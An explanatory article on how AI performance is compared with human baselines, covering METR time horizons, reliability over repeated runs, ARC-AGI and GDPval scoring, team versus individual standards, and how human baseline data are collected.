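# Judging AI performance against human baselines: individual workers, teams and reliability

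## What it means to compare an AI with people on a set of tasks

To compare an AI system with people, evaluators give both the same tasks and score the results by the same rule. They do this for programming, mathematics, reasoning puzzles and, increasingly, office work. The public often hears the outcome as a verdict that a system is, or is not yet, "human-level". That verdict depends on choices the evaluators made beforehand about which tasks to use, which people to compare against, how many tries to give each side, and how often a try has to succeed. Different choices can reverse the verdict even when the AI and its results are the same.

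A *task suite* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the most widely discussed belongs to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The version METR (2026) released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists a three-second example, picking the shell script out of four file names. Another example takes a skilled person eight hours and involves writing custom code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that replays old trades.

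The *human baseline is* the measured results of people on the same tasks, and a *baseliner* is a person whom the evaluators pay to attempt them. The baseline depends heavily on who these people are. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes to METR's own code as the people who maintained it. An AI that keeps up with the contractors has matched skilled programmers, but it may still be far behind the people who would normally do the job.

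An *individual standard* compares the AI with one person, who may be the average worker, a worker at a stated percentile or the best one available. A *team standard* compares it with what several people achieve by working together or by combining their separate results. Both standards use the *success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, either on one task or averaged over many. A lot of confusion comes from failing to distinguish a rate on one task from an average over many.

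### Ten tasks, three people and an AI

Suppose three people and an AI each try the same ten tasks once, and a tick marks a success.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 6 |
| Person B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | 6 |
| Person C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | 6 |
| At least one person | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 9 |
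| AI | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 7 |

The AI solved seven tasks and each of the three people solved six, so the AI beats both the average person and the best one. It loses to the group, which solved nine tasks in total, because B solved task 8 and C solved task 9. There is no measurement error here, so the two sides can disagree only about whether to compare the AI with each person or with all three together.

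The nine in the fourth row is a *combined score*, the share of tasks that at least one member of a group solves (here nine tenths). The group could have scored lower or higher by working together. Only B solved task 8, and counting it assumes that A and C would have recognised B's answer as correct. But discussion might also have helped the three solve task 10.

The comparison is also uneven, because the people had three attempts at each task between them and the AI had one. Running three copies of the AI would equalize the number of attempts, but it would help only if some copies succeeded on tasks that others failed, and we can't tell that from the score of seven.

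### Running the AI again

An AI that averages seven out of ten tasks over many runs could be behaving in quite different ways. It might solve the same seven tasks every time and never the other three. It might have an independent 70% chance of solving each task on each run. Or it might always solve five, never solve one, and solve each of the remaining four half the time (5 + 4 × ½ = 7).

Now run three copies. With a 70% chance everywhere, all three copies miss a given task with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so at least one copy solves it 97.3% of the time, or 9.7 tasks out of ten. All three copies solve it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or 3.4 tasks out of ten. The same sums for the other patterns give this:

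| | Average per run or person | Solved by at least one of three | Solved by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: same seven every run | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| AI: five always, four half the time, one never | 7 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| AI: 70% chance on every task | 7 | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| The three people | 6 | 9 | 3 |

So three copies can lose clearly to the three people, lose narrowly, or win, even though the average is seven in every case. Real systems seem to fall somewhere in the middle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of results, reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

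*Reliability* is how dependably an AI succeeds when it repeats the same task. Someone who hands over each job once and can't easily check the result cares far more about the last column of the table than the middle one. A trial run shows which jobs are safe to hand over if the AI always solves the same seven, but no job is safe if it has a 70% chance of solving each one.

Developers have started to publish scores of this stricter kind. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figure that, on a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The model's ordinary average can't be calculated from this score. It could be anywhere from 62.5%, if the model got every other question wrong on all five attempts, to 92.5%, if it got each of them wrong only once.

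*Correlated failures* are failures that fall on the same tasks more often than independent errors would. The example has them in an extreme form. If the copies' misses were independent at a 30% failure rate, all three would miss about 0.27 of a task in ten, on average. When the AI solves the same seven every run, all three copies miss three. The people look much closer to independent: each misses four in ten, so chance alone would have all three missing 0.64 of a task, and in fact they all missed one. (Ten tasks are far too few to conclude anything from that.)

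Repeated runs of one model show both how reliable it is and how often its copies fail on the same tasks. If a model repeats itself exactly, it is easier to know in advance which jobs it can do, but a second copy won't catch what the first one missed. Using a different model for the second attempt may not help as much as hoped. Kwa and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Part of that correlation must come from task difficulty, since easy tasks are easy for everybody, including people, so the figure does not by itself prove that AI systems share a distinctive blind spot.

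### The time horizon

A score of seven out of ten means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. An AI's *time horizon* is the task length at which its fitted success rate equals a stated value, such as 50% or 80%.

METR first orders the tasks by how long they take skilled people. For most tasks, it measures this by paying professionals to attempt them and timing the successful attempts. It then runs the AI on every task, currently six times each, and fits a smooth curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards near-certain failure on the longest. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

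In the ten-task example, suppose task 1 takes a skilled person one minute and each later task takes twice as long as the one before, up to 512 minutes for task 10. Nobody solved task 10, so someone would have to estimate its length, as METR also has to do. The AI solved tasks 1 to 7 and none of the later ones, so its 50% time horizon is between 64 minutes, the length of task 7, and 128 minutes, the length of task 8. Its 80% time horizon would be almost the same because its success drops so sharply between those two tasks, but real results are less regular. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which still solved several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI therefore simplifies a little when it describes the time horizon in *METR Time Horizons* as the longest task a model can complete.

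METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. The model's 50% time horizon is about sixteen hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% time horizon as four hours. The ratio between the two horizons was larger for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, which was measured on an older version of the suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of more than ten.

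Sixteen hours is also about as far as that suite can measure, and METR labels anything beyond it unreliable. Estimates below that limit were already very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours. Estimating where a model's success rate crosses 50% requires tasks on both sides of that point, and the suite was running out of tasks that the newest models fail. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

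A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a human. In a note on common misreadings, METR describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The most common misreading is that a model with a sixteen-hour horizon can work alone for sixteen hours. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. The human used for comparison is new to the project, more like a freelancer or a recent hire than someone who already knows it well.

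The figure also doesn't mean that anyone can safely delegate every shorter task. The AI fails half the time on tasks at the horizon, and it still fails often on tasks well below it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph which demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance. He is right about the 50% reading, and METR itself points out that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But his objection concerns the success rate at which people read the curve, and it doesn't undermine the method. The 50% reading still serves METR's main purpose, which is to place models from different years on one scale.

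Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time added almost no difficulty, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

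An AI's time horizon depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. On tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. Everyday work inside AI companies also seems harder for AI than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success falls as tasks get longer, as it does in METR's suite, but it starts much lower. Naam puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment of his own, and about 9 minutes for Google. Some of the gap arises because insiders who know the code finish sooner than the newcomers METR timed, so the same job counts as a shorter one. But Naam finds a gap of a factor of 33 or more between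 his figures and projections from the benchmark, which he thinks is too large for that difference to explain.

### The decisions, in order

Once there is a task suite, an evaluator has roughly these things to settle.

1. Whose performance is the standard? In the ten-task example the answer moves the bar from six to nine.
2. How to collect the human results: whom to pay, what tools and how much time to allow, and what to do about tasks that nobody finished. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January suite that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the others.
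3. How to score a team, and how many attempts the AI then gets. If three people tried each task, one run of the AI is too few. If the group gets credit for any correct answer among its members, someone has to say how the group would have known which answer was correct.
4. How to measure reliability, which means how many runs to make of each task and whether to report the average, the tasks solved at least once or the tasks solved every time.
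5. What happens as tasks get longer. People fail too, and more often on long tasks, so it is unfair to hold a falling AI curve against an imaginary human who always succeeds. If the two fitted curves meet, the task length at which they do so is the *crossing point*, and an AI can be ahead on one side of it and behind on the other.
6. Whether the failures are shared, between copies of one model, between different models and between people.
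7. What success rate to demand. This is the *required success rate*, and it feeds directly into forecasts through the *doubling time*, the time in which the best measured time horizon doubles. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is four times shorter at 80% than at 50%, and a factor of four is two doublings. At the pace of one doubling every four months that Newsroom America cites from METR's earlier chart, a forecaster who insists on 80% will name a date about eight months later than one who is content with 50%, provided that both horizons grow at the same rate.

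## Choosing between one worker, a percentile and a team as the standard

In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the test, launched it with two human scores, 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for a "human panel". Google's Gemini Deep Think has since scored 85%, which is 25 points above the average test-taker and 15 below the panel. ARC Prize had set the threshold for its $700,000 grand prize at the same 85%.

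### A panel that never sat the test

No member of the panel took the whole test. ARC Prize credits the panel with a task if at least two people solved it within two tries, and its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says that nine or ten people attempted each task on average. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people on about 33 grids each, drawn from 1,848 candidates, and kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its grids. This rule guaranteed the panel's 100% score, and a harder set of candidates would have produced the same score with more tasks discarded.

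*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that some very hard tasks also pass the filter by luck. If ten people try a task that only one person in nine can solve, the chance that nobody solves it is (8/9)¹⁰, or about 0.31, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 1/9 × (8/9)⁹, or about 0.38. The chance that two or more people solve it is therefore about 0.31, so nearly a third of such tasks would pass the filter and count towards the panel's 100%.

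As ARC Prize intended, the filter ensures that every task has been solved by someone without special training, so a developer can't blame an AI's failure on an impossible task. But the filter doesn't measure how well people do on the tasks, and the LessWrong author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

The earlier ARC-AGI-1 gives cleaner evidence that groups solve many more tasks than individuals, because its tasks existed before researchers tried them on the public. In *H-ARC* (2024), 98.8% of the public tasks were solved by at least one of the about ten online participants who tried each task, while the average participant solved 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the harder evaluation tasks. The gap was much smaller for strong individuals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%, and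 together solved every task.

The average human score also depends on how it is calculated and which tasks are included. ARC Prize's launch table lists it as 60%. Chollet and colleagues report that 62% of all attempts succeeded, including attempts on grids they later discarded. After selection, they report 66% when every attempt counts equally and 75% when every task does. The LessWrong author estimates from their chart of the ranking tasks that about 4.8 out of nine or ten people solved each task, which makes the average 53% or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about level with the 53% estimate but 22 points below the 75% average. The 53% estimate is the fairest one to compare with AI scores because it covers the same 120 tasks.

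### A percentile of whom?

A *percentile standard* compares the AI with the person who outperforms a stated share of some population. ARC Prize adopted a version of it for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and aim the player must discover without instructions. In the scoring that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the evaluators rank the people who completed each level by how few actions they needed, and take the person just below the middle, for example the third of four or five. They divide that person's action count by the AI's and square the result to get the AI's score on the level, so an AI that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit.

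ARC Prize first used the second-best player as its standard, which was stricter than the median. It switched to the median because a single lucky early choice could set the standard for a whole level, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The switch, together with a looser cap on each level's score, raised results by only about half a percentage point.

This median leaves out everyone who got stuck. With ten players, the standard is the sixth-best result if all of them finish a level, but the second-best if only two do. So the standard gets stricter as levels get harder. Getting stuck was common. ARC Prize published every play of the 25 public games, and the table adds up to 145 complete solves in 342 attempts, or 42%. On one game, two of fourteen players reached the end. The public games are the easier ones, and each counts as solvable by humans because at least two people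 finished it.

In September 2026 Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote on OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels and had in effect reached human-level performance on the test. That baseline is above the average player, who usually doesn't finish, but below the best player. The result also depends on the set-up. ARC Prize scored the same model at 62.7% on its standard set-up, which lacks OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

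The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) awards medals by approximate percentile, with gold going to roughly the top twelfth of contestants. Contestants work alone on six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2025 Google's and OpenAI's systems each scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. This matched the lowest-scoring gold medallists, and several teenagers scored higher. By July 2026 AI systems had achieved perfect scores, which no contestant can beat.

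A percentile is an incomplete standard unless it names the population being compared. "Gold-medal level" at the International Mathematical Olympiad refers to a contest among a few hundred school pupils whom their countries selected. A gold medallist ranks so far above most pupils of that age that a percentile among all of them means very little. The medal gives no percentile among professional mathematicians, because they can't enter.

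### One professional's work

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI with one professional at a time. The tasks cover 44 occupations, and OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own past work into tasks. Each task has a request and a finished deliverable, and takes a professional seven hours on average. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the occupation compared the AI's deliverable with the professional's without knowing which was which, and judged which was better. (The authors admit that the disguise was imperfect. Grok, Elon Musk's model, sometimes referred to itself by name.)

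Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that first round. Its deliverable was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 the scores were much higher. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 47.6% figure counts ties as wins for the AI, so 50% doesn't mean parity. An AI that wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 45 scores 55%, even though it loses more often than it wins.

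A score of 85% on GDPval doesn't put the AI at the 85th percentile of professionals. Graders would have to compare its work with many people's attempts at the same task to establish that, and GDPval has one human deliverable per task. An AI could score about 84%, with all occupations weighted equally, by beating the professional every time in 37 of the 44 occupations and losing every time in the other seven.

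Disagreement between graders also limits the score. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each expert independently picks the better deliverable with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, which gives *p* ≈ 0.82. An AI whose work was always slightly better would then win only about 82% of comparisons. Experts presumably agree more when one deliverable is much better, so an AI could score higher than this. Still, the estimate suggests that an AI scoring in the mid-eighties may already be close to producing the better deliverable on nearly every task, and that a few more points would be hard to interpret.

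Since then, reported results have increasingly left out the comparison with professionals. IBTimes UK gives GPT-6.2 Astra's result on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, only as a gain of 6.2 points over the previous model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reports results from its own version of GDPval in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. It puts GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 44% of head-to-head comparisons with Sol. These ratings help a buyer choose between the two models but don't show whether either is better than an accountant.

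GDPval also tests individual tasks, not whole jobs. Each request contains all the context, the AI gets one attempt, and work that depends on talking to other people is excluded. GDPval therefore doesn't measure how well a worker finds out what a client wants, even if that takes up half their week.

### Teams, and where they rank

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) compares teams of three students, who share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 world finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Even the best team's score probably understates what three good programmers could do with a computer each, because only one student on a team can type at a time.

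A team standard isn't necessarily stricter than an individual one. In the same summer, AI beat the best team of three at programming but lost to several individuals at mathematics. Who is on the team and what the rules allow matter at least as much as the team's size.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to place all these kinds of people on one scale, using published human results on technical and scientific benchmarks.

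| Standard | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| *GPT-5, for comparison* | *2.81* |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The order looks sensible, with a committee somewhat above a single expert and the best individuals far above both, but the evidence for the upper half is thin. The committee's position rests on two results. One is the 35% of problems that eight or so teams of mathematicians solved between them in the FrontierMath competition. The other, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is how often human experts agreed with each other, not a score for a committee's work. The top-performer figure rests on a leading player of a geography game and an IMO medallist's result on school competition problems. None of these benchmarks has results for both a committee and a top performer, so the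 table doesn't show which is better. The lab acknowledges that most of its groups have only two to four data points. When it adds common-sense benchmarks, the average human scores above the domain experts because the two groups took different tests.

### What forecasters are forecasting

Forecasts of advanced AI depend on the same choice, though it is often harder to spot. *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of very fast progress, draws on a forecast of when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its human research engineers, with every copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Together, the copies would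 produce 900 times as much as the company's research engineers would if they were all as productive as the best one.

When they come to estimate the abilities this takes, they use a different standard. Both the main text and the appendix require the AI to do as good a job overall as all the company's programmers combined. The two standards can be far apart. Take a company with three engineers and three kinds of work, and suppose these are their success rates:

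| | Training code | Data pipelines | Chip-level code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 90% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Engineer B | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Engineer C | 55% | 55% | 85% | 65% |
| Each job goes to the best engineer for it | 90% | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| AI | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The AI beats the best engineer by ten points on average, but the team beats the AI on every kind of work. If the company replaced all three engineers with the AI, it would therefore do worse on all of it. If it replaced only C, it would gain nothing on the first two kinds of work, where A and B already do better than the AI, and it would do worse on the chip-level code it presumably hired C for.

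Lifland and Jurkovic partly close this gap by also requiring the AI to handle tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. If "best engineer" then means whoever is best at each task, the bar is the one in the fourth row of the table, and the two definitions nearly coincide. If it means one particular person, the bar is 65%. They also require a fairly high success rate over a long time horizon, partly because they expect AI systems to be less well-rounded than the staff. A reader who takes "best engineer" literally will picture a considerably weaker system than the one whose arrival they are trying to date.

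The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, has a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that requires an AI to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person comes close to meeting this standard. Someone may be in the top tenth of tax lawyers and perhaps of chess coaches, but not also of actuaries, translators and air-traffic planners.

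Within any one occupation, however, the bar is quite modest. An AI just above the 90th percentile would still be worse than about one professional in ten, so a firm that recruits from the top of a field could still find better people for every post. The institute's definition covers far more occupations than the superhuman coder standard, but it sets a lower bar for programming. Two forecasters who use different definitions can therefore give different dates for "human-level AI" even if they agree about the technology.

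### One worker or the whole firm

A good reason to compare an AI with one person is that employers hire one person at a time. A firm considering giving its bookkeeper's work to an AI wants to know whether the AI does it as well as the bookkeeper or the next applicant, not whether it could match the entire finance department. Individual results are also easier to interpret, because nobody has to decide how a group would have divided the work.

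The individual standard also fits ordinary language better. No one person covers every field, and a tax lawyer who can't write chip-level code doesn't fall short of human ability. It seems odd to hold an AI to a "human-level" standard that every human fails, such as ARC-AGI-2's 100% or the institute's rule about every occupation. Both may be useful thresholds, but calling them "human-level" is misleading.

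The tax lawyer's gaps don't hurt her firm, though, because she can pass questions outside her field to a colleague. Organisations do most economically important work, and they rely on specialists to cover for each other. An AI that replaces the whole office has to match each specialist in that specialist's field, and in the table above an AI can outscore every individual overall without doing so in any field.

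Unlike a person, an AI can also run as many copies at once, as the definition of the superhuman coder assumes. The number of copies depends on the budget, so there is no obvious reason to compare one AI with one person. A team is therefore the fairer baseline, though if all the copies fail at the same tasks, adding more only speeds up the tasks they can already do.

Unlike an individual, a team has no natural size, which is a weakness of the team standard. *H-ARC* notes that the share of puzzles solved by at least one person would rise if a thousand people tried each puzzle instead of ten. Anyone who wants to deny that AI has caught up can therefore keep adding people. To prevent this, an evaluator who uses a team has to fix its size and membership before seeing the AI's score, preferably by copying a team that exists. With that condition, the team standard is the right one for any claim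 about running a company or a research programme, but it is usually too demanding for a claim about a single job.

### People who already use AI

All these comparisons use unaided people as the baseline, but fewer and fewer people work that way. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* argues that evaluators should measure a person and an AI working together, which it calls a centaur evaluation. It models the result as a production function *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the computing budget, *L* is minutes of human time and *Y* is how well the task gets done. Setting *K* to zero gives the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the AI alone. The lab also wants evaluators to report how much each extra minute of human time improves the result. Its researchers worry that because developers improve whatever the tests measure, testing AI alone will lead them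 to build AI that replaces people rather than helps them.

Defenders of the usual comparison can reply that a baseline of people using AI answers a different question. A score for mathematicians equipped with AI doesn't show whether AI has overtaken people at mathematics, because the AI contributed to that score. Such a baseline would also rise with each new model, so it couldn't be used to compare this year's AI with last year's.

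That reply works for claims about ability but not for claims about jobs. Suppose a worker alone scores 60, the AI alone scores 75, and the two together score 80. If the worker already has the AI, the employer is choosing between 80 with a salary to pay and 75 without one, rather than between the 75 and 60 that are usually compared. The choice then depends on whether the extra five points are worth the salary, and in medicine or bridge design they may be worth a great deal. If the worker keeps overruling correct answers, the joint score could fall below 75, and the case for replacement would be stronger than the usual comparison suggests.

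There are few measured results of this kind so far. The Stanford lab is still preparing its evaluations. Patwardhan and colleagues used separate human and AI results to calculate that professionals could save time and money, compared with working unaided, if they tried the model first, checked the output, and did the job by hand when it wasn't good enough. They didn't observe anyone working that way.

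### Matching the standard to the claim

Evaluators testing whether an AI can replace people should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the work, working with the tools they would otherwise use. If the claim is that the AI exceeds human ability, evaluators should compare it with the best that people have achieved without AI.

| Claim | Who should be on the human side | What the comparison cannot show |
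|---|---|---|
| The AI performs like an ordinary person | The average, or a stated percentile, of a named population, counting those who failed | Whether it can do any particular job |
| The AI can replace a worker | People who hold that job or would apply for it, using the AI they already have | Whether colleagues could manage without the help that worker gives them |
| The AI can replace a department | An actual department of fixed size, with each task going to whoever would normally get it | Whether the AI is better than the best specialist at anything |
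| The AI exceeds human ability at a task | The best individual and the best team, with enough time and a reason to try | Whether it is cheaper, or any good at other tasks |

By this rule, Gemini Deep Think's 85% on ARC-AGI-2 supports only the claim in the first row. OpenAI's score of 12 out of 12 problems at the ICPC is decent evidence for the claim in the last row, but only for short programming problems under contest rules. GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval supports a narrower version of the claim in the second row, that the AI can produce many of the documents a professional produces when someone else has worked out what to ask for.

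The institute's AGI definition amounts to applying the second row's standard to every non-physical occupation, with the bar at the 90th percentile. Even a high average across occupations can't show that an AI meets the definition, because falling short in one occupation is enough to fail.

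## Collecting human results that can bear the comparison

After deciding which people to compare an AI with, an evaluator still has to recruit them, get them to try the tasks, and decide what to do when they give up. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 113 human baselines and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons, even though claims of "super-human" AI often rest on such comparisons. They also published their criteria as a checklist for running human baselines.

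*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has a similar purpose. It requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers also have to justify summarising the human results with anything other than a mean or the measure used for the AI. If they have no human baseline, they have to explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment.

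For time horizons, the most important of these items is who took part. How researchers treat failed attempts also matters a good deal, as METR's results show.

### Finding the people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, to compare AI with the full range of human ability. That sample wouldn't work for METR's tasks. Most adults couldn't write custom code for a graphics chip even if they had eighty hours instead of eight, so nearly every attempt would fail, leaving hardly any completion times to record.

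METR therefore hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that these professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers".

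The sample is small. On the two sets of longer tasks in the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts on about 82 tasks, or roughly 3.5 per task. METR combines the times for each task with a *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of the product of *n* recorded times.

People's times vary a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If one person's time is typically off by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of *n* people's times is typically off by a factor of 2.3^(1/√*n*), or about 1.6 for three people and 1.3 for ten.

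A factor of 1.6 is a large error for one task, but random errors largely cancel over a whole suite. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. (The post's author says that AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis, so its exact figures need checking by someone else.)

Bias is the more serious part of Witkin's objection. If METR's baseliners are slower than the people they are meant to represent, METR will overestimate how long each task takes and therefore overestimate every AI's time horizon. Hiring more people from the same pool would reduce the random error but not the bias.

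*Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and collected 733 attempts. They have 31 participation records but don't report how many people took part, because their two sources of data had no common identifier for each person. Readers therefore can't tell how many people's abilities the results reflect.

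### The same test for people and AI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI. METR came close to this on most of its longer tasks. Its human baseliners worked in the same software environment as the AI agents. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

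Kwa and colleagues made an exception for RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research, and let baseliners use AI tools. They acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores. An AI that scores lower may therefore have been outperformed by a person using an older AI.

Even under identical conditions, people can spend time on things that have little to do with the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "ten-minute task" might therefore contain between two and a half and seven and a half minutes of work on the task itself. This may partly explain why Fithian found that human time predicts so little about AI difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

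On tasks that take a few seconds, this overhead would take much longer than the work, so METR timed its own employees using a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. The success rate is high partly because METR had dropped the tasks that more than one person failed.

### Pay and giving up

METR paid its outside baseliners for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. The bonuses discourage dawdling, which helps if the aim is to time people, but they also make it sensible to abandon a hard task.

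Suppose the bonus for a success is $200 (an invented figure), and someone who is stuck on a task has a 30% chance of finishing it with four more hours of work. Staying with the task is worth $60 in expected bonus, or $15 an hour. If a fresh one-hour task offers a 70% chance of the same bonus, switching to it is worth $140 an hour.

Kwa and colleagues say that their scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The recordings also showed people giving up on tasks that seemed within their ability, possibly because they were bored or interrupted. Others didn't have the expertise.

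The 286 successes came from 558 attempts, a success rate of 51%. An appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same number of successes, which would make the rate 62%. The rate was often below half on the longer tasks. With these failures counted, the human time horizon would be only about an hour and a half, which METR considers artificially low.

To measure how often people succeed, an evaluator would have to remove the temptation to leave early. RE-Bench comes closer to this. METR gave people a fixed eight hours and told them to get the best score they could, then set the pass mark for AI at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. This design makes leaving early less attractive, but it doesn't show how long people need to reach a given result. Because the pass mark is an average, some of the people whose scores were used to set it also fell below it.

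### What a failed attempt is worth

Suppose three people try a task. Two succeed, in 60 and 90 minutes, and the third gives up after 240. METR would leave out the third person and record √(60 × 90) ≈ 73 minutes.

The third person's 240 minutes are still informative, because this person would have needed longer than that to finish. With 240 minutes as a lower bound, the geometric mean is at least (60 × 90 × 240)^(1/3) ≈ 109 minutes. Other reasonable conventions give other lengths:

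| Convention | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Fastest person | 60 minutes |
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's method) | 73 minutes |
| Ordinary average of the successes | 75 minutes |
| Middle person of the three | 90 minutes |
| Geometric mean, with the failure as a lower bound | at least 109 minutes |
| All the time worked, divided by the number of successes | 195 minutes |

An employer who pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones would care about the last row. The middle person's time is useful because it stays at 90 minutes however long the third person would have taken. But it can't be calculated when more than half the people fail, as they often did on METR's longer tasks.

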